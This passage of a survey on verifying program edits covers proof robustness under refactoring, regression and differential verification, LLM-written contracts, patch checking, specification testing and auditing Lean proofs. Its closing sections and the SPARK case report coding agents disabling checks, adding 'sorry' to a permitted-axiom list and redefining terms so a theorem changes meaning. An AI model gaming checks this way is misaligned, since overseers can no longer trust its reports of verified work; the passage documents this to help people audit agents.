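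| Refactoring | Human-written proofs | Model-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the result | 100% | 100% |
| Move the body into a helper | 2% | 10–25% |
| Swap operands | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition | 67% | 88–100% |
| Move a branch into a helper | 18% | 20–25% |

Moving code into a helper is the easiest change to certify but the most likely to break an old proof. Nearly all the human-written proofs unfold the function and then work on the code inside, which after the refactoring is just a call to the helper. In the program lastDigit, for example, Lean's simplification step stopped because there was nothing to simplify.

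The model-written proofs held up better, but the comparison covers only 21 to 25 very short programs, none of them recursive. Some of these proofs first state that the function equals its original body and have Lean confirm this by unfolding. When a refactoring created a helper, such proofs survived in all six programs where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 for other proofs. But they failed in all three programs where the refactoring swapped operands or reversed a condition, because Lean could no longer confirm the equation by unfolding alone.

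Adding the helper's name to the list of definitions that a proof unfolds repaired 109 of the 139 proofs that a new helper had broken, including 51 of the 54 human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 model-written ones. The typical repair changed two tokens on one line.

The new versions still meet their specifications because they return the same results as the old ones. RefactorProof deliberately withholds the certificate from the old proof, so its survival rates measure only how often a proof's text can be reused. A team that keeps the certificate can carry the guarantee over without repairing anything.

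But the guarantee then depends on the old code, so the team has to keep the old definition and its proof alongside the new version. Each further refactoring adds another definition and certificate to the chain. If the team repairs the old proof script to work on the new version instead, it can delete the old definitions and certificates.

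## Proving that an edit changes only what it should

A bug fix should change a program's behavior in one place and leave the rest alone, but many fixes fail to do that. Charalambous and colleagues cite a study of major operating systems in which 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes made after release were incorrect.

An ordinary equivalence check can't separate intended changes in behavior from unintended ones, so it rejects every bug fix, good or bad. Edit B makes `average` return 0 for an empty list, the one input it was meant to change, and a full equivalence check would report that input as a counterexample. Someone then has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. Strichman and Godlin's *Regression Verification*, an early proposal for comparing program versions by proof, notes that a single change can produce an exponential number of counterexamples, too many to approve one by one.

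It is more practical to decide in advance where the versions may differ and to prove that they agree everywhere else. Conditional equivalence limits the difference to certain inputs, so that edit B only has to preserve the results for nonempty lists. The difference can also be limited to certain outputs, so that an edit may change the height of a box but not its width.

### Comparing versions one function at a time

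Strichman and Godlin based *regression verification* on regression testing, in which developers run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and look at any outputs that changed. Regression verification replaces the test runs with a proof. It also uses the old version in place of a formal specification, which few programmers write and which can be as hard to write as the code itself.

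The similarity of the versions also makes the proof easier. Suppose a function `price` calls a long function `tax`, and an edit changes only `price`:

old: price(x) = x + tax(x)
new: price(x) = tax(x) + x

The checker replaces both calls to `tax` with an *uninterpreted function*, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so it doesn't have to look inside `tax`. Both calls receive x, so both return the same unknown value t, and x + t = t + x. Strichman's talk *Regression Verification* describes RVT, a tool for C that Godlin built on this principle. RVT pairs up the functions of the two versions. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it can treat both as the same uninterpreted function when it checks their callers.

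The same method works for many recursive functions. If an edit changes `xs[0] + sum(rest)` to `sum(rest) + xs[0]`, the checker assumes that the inner calls return the same result, replaces both with one unknown value and compares the resulting expressions. The proof covers only inputs on which both versions terminate.

Uninterpreted functions can cause false alarms, because the checker ignores what the functions do. If an edit changes `is_even(x)` to `is_even(x + 2)`, the result is the same, but a checker that treats `is_even` as unknown can't prove this. Bug fixes cause a bigger problem, because if a fix changes what `tax` returns, one unknown function can no longer stand for both versions of `tax`. Strichman and Godlin point out that this also affects every function that calls `tax`, directly or indirectly.

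### Failing no more often than before

Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012), in *SymDiff*, presented a tool that checks equivalence and shows the user where two versions behave differently. It works on Boogie, a language made for verification, into which other tools translate C, C# and x86 machine code. A year later, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, used SymDiff to check a weaker property than equivalence. An assertion is a condition that must hold at a certain point in a program, and the new version only has to satisfy this rule for every input:

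if the old version passes all its assertions, the new version passes all of its own.

One of their examples is a C function that copies text into a buffer with room for `size` characters. The buggy loop continues while `*src && i < size - 1`, and the fix swaps the two conditions to `i < size - 1 && *src`. C evaluates the left side first, so the buggy version reads the next character before checking that `i` is below the limit.

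Proving outright that the fixed version is safe requires a description of both buffers' sizes, a guarantee that they don't overlap, and a loop invariant. The relative proof needs none of these. Lahiri and colleagues put the assertion Valid(p) before every access to an address p and leave Valid undefined. The proof must then hold for every possible meaning of Valid, including one in which only the addresses the old version accessed are valid. So the new version passes only if it never accesses an address that the old one didn't. The tool proves this for the fix. When the two versions are swapped, it finds a counterexample with size 0, where the buggy version reads a character and the fixed one doesn't.

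After the loop, both versions write a zero to mark the end of the text, even if the size is 0 and the buffer has no room for it. The check accepts this error because the old version has it too, and it would also accept an edit that fixed nothing.

Lahiri and colleagues tried the method on seven small programs with loops. For six of them, the tool found every fact the proof needed, and for the seventh, a person had to supply one. In another test, they checked 127 altered versions of seven C programs for uses of null pointers, unrolling each loop only twice. Checking each new version by itself produced warnings for 110 of them, and comparing it with the old version reduced this to 50. Most of the remaining warnings were probably false too, since the alterations were seldom related to null pointers.

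### A fix that the caller can't see

Charalambous and colleagues (2026) define the allowed difference in terms of outputs. In their example, simplified here, a function `shrink` should trim a box by 2 in each direction, but the old version leaves the height unchanged.

```
old shrink(b):      w = b.w - 2,   h = b.h
new shrink(b):      w = b.w - 2,   h = b.h - 2

usable_width(b):    return the w that shrink(b) gives
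```

For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old version gives 8 by 6 and the new one 8 by 4. A check of the whole result reports a difference, but `usable_width` returns 8 both times. To prove that the fix can't affect this caller, the system uses a contract for the old `shrink`:

- it requires valid pointers to both boxes;
- it may modify only the new box's width and height;
- it ensures that the new width is b.w − 2.

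The contract leaves the height open. The proof takes three steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes a contract for the old function.
2. **Enforce.** ESBMC, a verifier that turns C code into formulas for a solver, tries to prove that every run of the old function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's counterexample, including the line at fault when the code wrote to memory that the contract doesn't list. It has five attempts.
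3. **Replace.** ESBMC compares the versions on an arbitrary box. The new function runs as written, but the contract stands in for the old one, so the old result can be any box with width b.w − 2, whatever its height. ESBMC then proves that the two widths are equal.

The model can't cause a false proof by writing a bad contract. If it writes that the new height is b.h − 2, enforcement fails because the old function doesn't change the height. If the contract is too vague, for example because it omits the width, it passes enforcement, but in the third step the old width could be anything, so ESBMC reports a difference that doesn't exist.

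### The theorem and what it assumes

Let O(x) and N(x) be the sets of results that the old and new versions can return for input x, and C(x) the set that the contract allows. Let S be the set of inputs on which the old version behaved acceptably, and write o ~ n if two results agree on everything the caller reads. Charalambous and colleagues require two conditions:

1. O(x) ⊆ C(x) for every x;
2. c ~ n for every x in S, every c in C(x) and every n in N(x).

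Their theorem states that the versions then agree wherever they should:

o ~ n for every x in S, every o in O(x) and every n in N(x).

The proof takes one step. By the first condition, o is in C(x), and the second condition holds for every result in C(x), so it holds for o. Enforcement establishes the first condition, and replacement establishes the second. For the 10 by 6 box, C(x) contains every box of width 8, including the 8 by 6 box that the old code returns, and all of them have the same width as the new 8 by 4 box.

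The contract describes only what the caller needs from the old version. According to Charalambous and colleagues, the summaries in RVT, SymDiff and differential assertion checking are harder to write because they have to describe a function completely.

In the implementation, S contains the inputs on which the old version ran without memory errors, division by zero, arithmetic overflow and similar faults. The new version must also avoid these faults on those inputs, so a fix that adds a memory leak fails the check even if it returns the same values.

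The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that both versions terminate. O(x) and N(x) contain only the results of runs that finish, so if the new `shrink` loops forever, N(x) is empty. The second condition then holds automatically, because there is no new result to compare, and a fix that hangs the program passes the check. As with partial equivalence, catching this requires a separate termination proof.

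The second assumption is that a function that passes enforcement writes only to the memory its contract lists, even when two pointers refer to the same memory. The third is that the verifier is correct, so ESBMC and z3 are in the trusted base. Like Alive2, the system produces no certificate for a separate checker.

A contract also passes enforcement trivially if no input satisfies its requirements, so the system tests for this and reports such cases as inconclusive.

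Real functions call other functions, which call still others, and writing contracts for hundreds of them in one pass would be impractical, so the system writes them only down to a chosen depth. At that depth it assumes a function may change any memory it can reach, and it ignores the functions below it. This keeps the proof valid but makes false alarms more likely.

### Few proofs, but no false ones

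Charalambous and colleagues tested the checker on EqBench-C, a benchmark of 272 pairs of C programs, 147 of them labeled "equivalent". They first compared the programs directly, then tried contracts on the pairs that remained undecided.

| Method | Decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| Plus contracts by Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
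| Plus contracts by Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| Plus contracts by Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

The checker ran out of time or failed on the other pairs. Nine of the apparent false alarms were mistakes in the benchmark, which labeled differing programs as equivalent. The one missed difference comes from the theorem's first assumption, since those two programs agree on every input where the old one stops.

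The absence of false proofs is good evidence for the direct comparison but little evidence for the contracts. With Opus, the contracts settled 35 more pairs, of which 26 were false alarms and 9 were real differences. None was a new proof of equivalence, which is what someone checking a bug fix wants. The benchmark also compares complete outputs, so it doesn't test the case partial contracts are meant for, where a caller reads only part of the result.

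The models were better at writing contracts. On 51 C programs averaging about 17 lines, Opus and Qwen each wrote contracts that passed both enforcement and replacement for 36 programs, and Kimi did so for 40. Most passed on the first attempt. On six functions from a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, Opus and Kimi each succeeded with five and Qwen with three.

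The researchers also asked whether these contracts were as tight as they could be. Contract A is at least as tight as contract B if B allows every result that A allows, and a solver can often check this. They had each model strengthen its contracts for up to five rounds. The final contract was no tighter than the first for 18 of 20 functions with Opus, 13 of 15 with Kimi and 14 of 18 with Qwen. They conclude that it is reasonable to stop once a contract satisfies the caller. But their tool couldn't rank the contracts in about 40% of the comparisons, and the models only tightened conditions of the kind they had already written. In a 17-line program, there may also be little left to describe beyond what the caller reads.

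### PatchGuru: working out what the edit was for

A contract for the old code can't be used to detect that a fix doesn't work, so someone has to describe the intended difference. *P3* (Sharma, Schemmel and Cadar, 2025) calls a description of the new version in terms of the old one a *patch specification*, and notes that it is often easy to write when a full specification would be hard. For the box, it could be "the same width as before, and the old height minus 2".

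Developers rarely write formal specifications of their changes, but they do explain them in English. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to turn these explanations into checks. It reads a pull request (a proposed code change with its description and discussion) and any linked bug reports, then writes a program containing both versions of the changed function, test inputs, and assertions about how the results should compare. Some assertions cover behavior that should stay the same, and others cover behavior that should change or is new.

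One pull request for Marshmallow, a Python library that checks and converts data, was supposed to make its URL validator accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. PatchGuru wrote assertions that both versions accept ordinary valid addresses, that both reject invalid ones, and that only the new version accepts file addresses, and all of them passed. To broaden these assertions, PatchGuru then added an address that began with `FILE://` in capitals, which the new version rejected. Comparing old and new outputs would have missed this bug because the old version rejected the address too.

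When an assertion fails, the model reviews the failure and decides whether the code or the assertion is wrong. In the main experiment, this review cut PatchGuru's warnings from 195 to 39. The researchers estimate that about 13% of the original 195 were correct.

The experiment covered 400 pull requests that developers had already reviewed and accepted. They came from four large Python projects, and each changed a single function. PatchGuru built a working comparison for 336 of them, taking an average of 8.9 minutes and 7 cents per request. It gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were right. Seven of these concerned changes that behaved well but were inaccurately described by the developers, and 17 concerned bugs in the code. Twelve of the bugs were still present and previously unknown. The developers confirmed all twelve and fixed eleven.

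Testora, an earlier tool, looks for differences between versions and asks a model whether each was intended. It raised 22 warnings on the same requests, and 7 were correct. OpenAI's Codex, which reviewed the code without running such comparisons, found 12 of PatchGuru's 24 cases. On 40 other requests, Codex raised 23 warnings, and 2 were correct.

More than half of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from inputs that the real program would never pass to the function. Three came from assertions that didn't match what the developers intended, and a similar mismatch could make PatchGuru approve a bad change. The assertions also check the change only on the inputs that come with them. When the researchers planted small bugs in the new code, PatchGuru's checks caught 70% of them, the projects' own tests caught 58%, and the two together caught 81%.

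### DeepDiff: when the old code was wrong without crashing

It seems clear that a security fix must stop the crash on the input that exposed the flaw and should preserve the program's behavior on every input that didn't crash the old version. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) tests this rule on flaws in C and C++ programs.

One of the flaws was in OpenSC, software for smart cards. A function converts a name to a number and uses the number as a position in a table without checking that the table is long enough. The developers' patch adds the check. Sarker and Lahiri also made a faulty patch that rejects every name it can convert, because a condition is reversed. It compiles, passes the project's tests and stops the crash. But given an ordinary name, the old program creates a file and the patched one doesn't, so running both programs once on such a name reveals the fault.

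DeepDiff has Claude Opus 4.6 read the old and new code and suggest inputs on which they might differ. Another model call turns the suggestions into actual inputs, and DeepDiff discards any that crash the old program. It runs both versions on the rest and compares the values that the patched function writes to its variables.

The test set had 251 faulty patches, which the researchers made by altering the developers' patches, for example by swapping "and" with "or". It also had 134 correct patches, nearly all written by the developers. All 385 stopped the original crash.

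| Method | Faulty patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run the new version and look for crashes | 6% | not reported |
| Compare versions on variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Compare versions on inputs suggested by Claude | 64% | 18% |
| Have Claude read the code without running it | 79% | 19% |

Reading the code gave the best results in this test, but its findings are only hypotheses. When the researchers ran 2,898 harmless inputs built from Claude's suggestions, about 65% exposed a difference. Artificial mistakes such as a swapped operator may also be easier to notice than those an agent would make when writing a patch from scratch.

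Sarker and Lahiri traced only 29% of the false alarms on correct patches to weaknesses in the comparison, such as mistaking a renamed variable for a change. Many of the others probably flagged real changes that the developers intended. For example, in another OpenSC function, a status below 0 signals an error. The old code released a file record when the status was 0 and then used the record, which caused a crash. When the status was negative, it ignored the error and carried on. The patch releases the record and returns an error only when the status is negative. This stops the crash but also changes the result for inputs that had never caused one.

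The patch is correct. The rule is too strict because a program can be wrong without crashing. The same problem affects the set S in the contract theorem if it includes every input on which the old version ran safely. Excluding the negative codes from the comparison would allow the patch, but someone has to know that the old behavior for those codes was a mistake. DeepDiff instead gives developers the input and lets them decide.

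### The height is still unchecked

Suppose the new `shrink` set the height to 0 instead of b.h − 2. The old function and its contract would be the same, the widths would still agree, and the proof for `usable_width` would still hold unchanged. A function that computes the area of the box would return a different result, but it would also do so after the correct fix, because both edits change the height. To tell the two edits apart, the specification must state what the height should be.

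## Writing and testing a specification for new behavior

The old `shrink` doesn't determine what the new height should be, so someone has to specify it. A proof that the code meets the specification can't reveal a mistake in the specification, so the specification needs its own tests.

### Sorting without losing numbers

Suppose a function `sort` drops repeated numbers, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], and its owner now wants [1, 3, 3]. Proving that the old and new versions agree on lists without repeats isn't enough, because a new version that returned an empty list for every list with repeats would also pass.

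The obvious requirement for a specification is that the output is in ascending order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

An empty list always meets this requirement, so the output also has to depend on the input. One might add that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input. This rules out the empty list, but the old function also passes, so the specification would certify the very bug that the edit should fix. What the owner wants is a *rearrangement* of the input, in which every number occurs as often as before:

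count(v, out) = count(v, xs) for every number v.

Now [1, 3, 3] is the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 3]. The two formulas together determine the output for any list, because the smallest number has to come first, as many times as it occurs, then the next smallest, and so on.

The specification leaves the method open. Here is a simple one:

```
def sort(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        out = insert(x, out)
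    return out
```

The helper `insert` puts a number `x` in its place in an ordered list. Its contract requires an ordered list and ensures that the result is ordered and contains one more `x`, with all other counts unchanged. The proof for `sort` uses the loop invariant that after k passes, `out` is ordered and is a rearrangement of the first k numbers of `xs`. The invariant holds at the start, when `out` is empty, and each pass preserves it because of the contract of `insert`. After the last pass, k is the length of `xs`, so the invariant is the same as the specification of `sort`.

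If the function can modify the caller's list, count(v, xs) in this specification has to refer to the list as it was before the call. Otherwise a function could empty the caller's list, return an empty list and pass. The specification also doesn't set the order of ties. If the function sorts people by age, two people of the same age can come out in either order, and anyone who needs them to stay in their original order has to add that requirement.

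### Forms a specification can take

The formulas for `sort` are postconditions, and the requirement that `insert` receive an ordered list is a precondition. Pre- and postconditions work well when a few short properties determine the correct result. For code that applies many interacting rules, a slow reference program is often easier to write.

Amazon Web Services has a reference program for part of its authorization engine, the software that decides whether a request may access a customer's data. Customers can write patterns such as photo-\*.jpg, where the star stands for any text. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, defines matching with a recursive function of about ten lines. If the pattern starts with a star, the function tries both dropping the star and keeping it while skipping one character of the text. In the worst case this takes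 exponentially many steps. The verified production version needs only quadratically many, but it is 220 lines long, and half of those lines are there only for the proof. The team proved that the two return the same result for every input. However, a reference program allows only one answer for each input, even where several would be acceptable.

The specification for code that stores data can use an *abstract model*. A hash table stores its entries in an array, but its users only need it to behave like a mathematical map from keys to values. The specification requires each operation to have the same effect on the table as on the map, so storing a value under one key doesn't change the values under other keys. The proof requires a relation between the array and the map, similar to the simulation relations between two versions of a loop.

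A protocol's specification must state properties of the whole conversation, such as that an eavesdropper never learns the key two computers agree on. Even if every function on both sides meets its own contract, the protocol can still leak the key, because no single contract covers what an attacker might do with the messages.

None of these forms normally covers running time. A function that tries every rearrangement of a list until it finds an ordered one meets the specification for `sort`, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. Running time can also affect security, because an attacker can learn about a secret key by timing an encryption function that runs longer for some keys than for others.

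### 49,280 obligations and two wrong programs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The software includes encryption methods, some of them meant to withstand quantum computers, programs for secure connections such as TLS and SSH, and a messaging client. GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, contracts and loop invariants from published standards. GNATprove turned these into *proof obligations*, formulas that must be true for the code to meet its contracts, and passed them to SMT solvers. When a proof failed, the agent used the error message to try again. An agent wrote Isabelle proofs for two obligations that the solvers couldn't handle. A human supervisor wrote no code or proofs, but gave general directions and reviewed the results, partly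 because the agents sometimes disabled a check instead of satisfying it.

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. A person, not an agent, wrote the hash table that accounts for 5,039 of those obligations. For most modules, the proofs show only safety properties like those in proof-carrying code: the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it. Only a few parts are proved to compute the right results, including the SHA hash functions, AES encryption, one key-exchange method and the hash table. None of the secure-connection programs has a proof that it follows its protocol correctly or that the protocol is secure.

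Philipp estimates, from one comparison, that supervising the project took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable manual work would have. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to implement FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and prove the code free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents on the same task took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including the time for review and for building the agents' instruction file lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it doesn't show how much time agents save on full proofs of correctness, which are usually much harder.

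The proofs did not detect two serious defects. FrodoKEM spreads a message over many numbers, and the number of message bits that go into each depends on the security level. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set in the standard. Every proof obligation still held because the code had no run-time errors. *Known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published correct values, exposed the mistake, but only when they covered the larger parameter sets.

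The other defect was in SSH. After two computers agree on a secret K, each of them derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard and the agent's code differ in the middle two:

standard: hash(K, H, X, session identifier)
agent: hash(K, X, H, session identifier)

H is a summary of the opening exchange, and X identifies the key. In a test against OpenSSH, the standard program for such connections, the connection seemed to start normally because its opening steps depend only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed. The test needed an independently written program because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without errors.

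Philipp describes the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Missing" might be more accurate than "wrong", because the obligations never covered what the encoder should compute. Writing a specification would have helped only if its author had read the standard correctly. An agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in the code, the tests and the specification. Philipp therefore wants people to review specifications against the standard, and suggests that standards bodies publish formal versions of their documents.

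The supervisor required the agents' encryption code to pass two tools that test for timing leaks, TIMECOP and dudect. Passing them is evidence that the running time doesn't depend on the secret key, but it isn't a proof.

### Looking for wrong programs that pass

As with the empty list, one can test any specification by searching for wrong results that it accepts. The simplest method is to run it on examples. A specification for `sort` should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject [1, 3], [3, 1, 3] and the empty list. For a bug fix, the old code already provides a wrong output, and a specification that accepts it is wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, includes both the faulty and the corrected code. Language models wrote its specifications, which had to pass a series of checks before inclusion, some by other models that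 looked for flaws.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested specifications this way in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications and proofs for Rust code. They produced wrong outputs, typically about 2,600 per problem, mostly by running deliberately damaged versions of the correct solutions. They turned 85% of the postconditions into programs that judge an output and ran them on these wrong outputs. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that expert review had missed. In one problem, a function should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each result to be either −1 or a valid position, so it accepted [−9, −8].

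Another method, mutation, doesn't need a list of right and wrong answers. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes a small change to a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, either the change doesn't affect what the program does or the specification is too weak. One example program returns the numbers that two arrays have in common. Its specification required every number in the result to be in both arrays, but didn't require every number in both arrays to be in the result. Deleting the `if` block that adds numbers to the result makes the function always return an empty list, but the function still passes verification.

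Amaral and colleagues tried the method on 794 real programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They examined 284 of the surviving changes by hand and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. The method can miss others, because a change may make verification fail for an unrelated reason, such as the verifier no longer being able to show that a loop stops.

When code and specification disagree, either may be wrong. In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating agents that write Lean programs and prove them correct. For one task, a standard algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook version, which passed every test another agent had devised. But the proof failed, and an agent found a network on which the program violated the specification. Opus 5 changed the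 code and completed the proof.

Li and colleagues present this as a bug that testing missed. But they report that the specification departs from the textbook definition when a connection is listed twice. The system could only treat the mismatch as an error in the code, because its rules forbid changing the specification. In a real project, someone would have to find out which definition the users need.

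### Amazon's authorization engine

If a new program should mostly behave like an old one, developers can use the old program to test the new one's specification. Amazon's authorization engine runs more than a billion times a second, and after about a decade the company found it hard to change without risking some customer's access. Over four years, a team built a replacement in Dafny and compiled it to Java. Nobody had a formal description of the old engine, so the team wrote one from its code and documentation.

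They proved 52 properties that they expected the specification to have. One was that a rule denying a request overrides any rule allowing it, as Amazon promises in its documentation. A failed proof would have pointed to a mistake in the specification or to surprising behavior in the old engine.

They also ran a simple executable version of the specification against the old engine on generated inputs. Random requests seldom match any rule, so they are denied immediately and test very little. The team therefore wrote generators that produce rules and requests that often match. They found 13 differences and corrected them.

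Throughout 2023, the new engine ran in the background on real requests, while customers received only the old engine's answers. The team started with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. They found seven more mismatches, all caused by the specification rather than by errors in the proofs or the tools. In one case, the team had ignored milliseconds in dates to keep the proofs simple, assuming they couldn't matter, but they changed some decisions.

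The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. If these were independent samples, one could be 95% confident that the engines disagree on fewer than three requests in 10¹⁵. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests a second could still see a disagreement about every four days. Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024, ran the old one in the background for another month and found no differences. The new engine is about three times as fast.

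The team can now certify changes that alter behavior. To add a feature, they first change the specification and prove that it is backward compatible with the previous one, then prove that the new code meets it. Comparing specifications is easier than comparing versions of the optimized code because the specifications are much simpler. The team has no such proof for the Java compiler they wrote for Dafny, and they checked its output by testing, by review and with a separate analysis tool.

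Cedar, a newer Amazon language for access rules, had no old engine to copy. Its developers wrote a simple model, proved properties of it, and separately wrote the production code in Rust. They then compared the two on random inputs. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports that this comparison found 25 bugs and that failed proofs revealed four. According to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), the bugs were in both the model and the code, and the developers sometimes used the Rust code to check the model before trying to prove properties of it.

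This method works only to the extent that the versions are independent. Philipp suggests having separate agents write programs and tests from the same standard, which was once too expensive for most projects. Two agents built on the same model may still misread a sentence in the same way.

### Reviews that expire

A specification can be consistent, strict and about the wrong thing, and only someone who knows what it is for can notice that. A person's approval can also go out of date. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, present a tool that helps people review Lean theorems and tells them when a change calls for another look. Their example is a function that forces a number x into a range:

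clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x)).

One theorem states that if lo ≤ hi, the result is never greater than hi. To check whether the condition is necessary, a reviewer can have ProofPatch remove it. The tool then finds a counterexample, since the result is 1 when lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1. The condition is therefore necessary, and the reviewer approves the theorem. A second theorem states, under the same condition, that the result is never less than lo. Its proof works without the condition, so the reviewer sends the theorem back. ProofPatch also tests whether a theorem's conditions contradict each other, as n < 3 and n > 5 do, because such a theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

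Suppose a colleague or an agent later rewrites the function as min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but clamp(5, 0, 7) changes from 5 to 0. Every proof still passes and the text of every theorem is unchanged, but the theorems now describe a different function. ProofPatch stores each approval with a fingerprint of the theorem and all the definitions it depends on, so it requires a new review of every theorem about `clamp`, including two that use it only indirectly. Reviewers can also lock a definition or theorem, and the tool then blocks any patch that changes it.

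Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Mathlib, treating all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions as if a person had approved them. ProofPatch sent 118 of the theorems back for review. A tool that compared only the text of the theorems would have sent back 94, including 54 that did not need review, and missed 78 of the 118.

ProofPatch itself missed no relevant changes, but this follows from how the researchers defined them. They count a change as relevant if Lean's kernel can't confirm, by unfolding definitions and computing, that the old and new versions are the same, and ProofPatch applies the same test. Some of the repeat reviews were unnecessary. In one case, 27 theorems went back for review because of a new definition that is provably equal to the old one, although the kernel can't confirm this by computing.

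The automatic checks find few of the most important mistakes. Of 1,527 formal statements that people had compared with the original English, checks for counterexamples and contradictory conditions flagged 47, and 45 of these were unfaithful. When the tool also checked for unnecessary conditions, it caught only 8% of the unfaithful statements. A language model caught 87%, but on graduate-level mathematics only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged were unfaithful.

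### How often models succeed

In May 2026, proof looked like the hardest part of the work. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each VeriContest task. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given the code and specification, it wrote a valid proof for 13.82%. It produced all three from the English description for 6.76%.

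Agents that can run a checker and revise their work do far better on proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's 1,007 problems (the benchmark has since dropped one) into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. Its agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, but 71% passed on the first submission. To check that the translated specifications kept their original meaning, Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of them on correct and incorrect outputs and reviewed the others, partly by sampling. They found no errors.

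VERINA, an older benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, is now too easy. Li and colleagues report that ordinary coding agents with four different models wrote correct code and proofs for every task when given the specifications. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* reports a median program length of one line for the 46 tasks with human-written proofs and eight lines for 139 others. On AlgoVeri, a harder set of 77 classical algorithms, ordinary agents solved 69 to 71 and Maestro solved 75 or 76. Whole projects are still difficult. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with several modules each, reports that the best agent fully solved 27 when it had to write both code and proofs. The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to the organization of large projects.

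In all of these results except GPT-5.5's, people or an earlier process supplied the specification. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, had models write their own specification from an English description, then write code and prove that the code meets it. A program compared each specification with a list of requirements that people had prepared. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of four models, on 100 problems in each language.

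| Language | Code accepted | Accepted, and specification complete | Code accepted with a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 | 87 |
| Java | 90 | 65 | 96 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 | 98 |
| Python | 79 | 76 | 95 |

In C, more than half of the accepted programs met an incomplete specification. Some of these specifications may be more complete than the comparison shows, because it doesn't count requirements written in a form it can't process. Qian and colleagues then had the model list the requirements in English before formalizing them, and use the verifier's messages to repair its code. Complete successes rose from 239 of the 400 problems to 262. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) finds the same kind of gap in another system and warns against counting every program that a prover accepts as a success.

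Better specifications also make the proofs harder. When Kimi K2.7 listed the requirements first, its Rust specifications covered 76% of what people had asked for, up from 70%, but the verifier accepted only 60 of its programs, down from 91. Complete successes fell from 57 to 43.

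## Accepting a long series of self-made changes

An agent that keeps improving its own code can submit far more changes than people can review. Each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so a mistake that gets through can stay in every later version.

### Auditing one certificate

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors want to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Anyone who accepts code from an agent should therefore do more than look for error messages. For a program written in Lean, the audit has five parts:

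1. The kernel accepts the whole proof. The recipient should run the kernel again in a separate process, because code that runs while Lean reads a file can add a theorem without sending it through the kernel.
2. No step is unproved. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof. The editor still shows a theorem as proved if the `sorry` is in another lemma that the theorem uses.
3. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, and a `sorry` anywhere in the proof shows up there as an extra axiom.
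4. The theorem and all the definitions it depends on are the ones the recipient asked for.
5. The code in the theorem is the code that will run.

Trivet applies much the same conditions as parts 1 to 4 to its language model's proofs.

An agent can change what a theorem means without touching its text. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a file that contains its own definition of `IsGreatest`, a Mathlib term. The theorem looks the same and compiles, but is now about something else. The list of axioms also won't reveal an assumption that the agent has added to the theorem as an extra condition.

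Agents have also weakened checks to make them pass. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an agent added `sorry` to an audit's list of permitted axioms. The list, the checker and the original theorem should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them.

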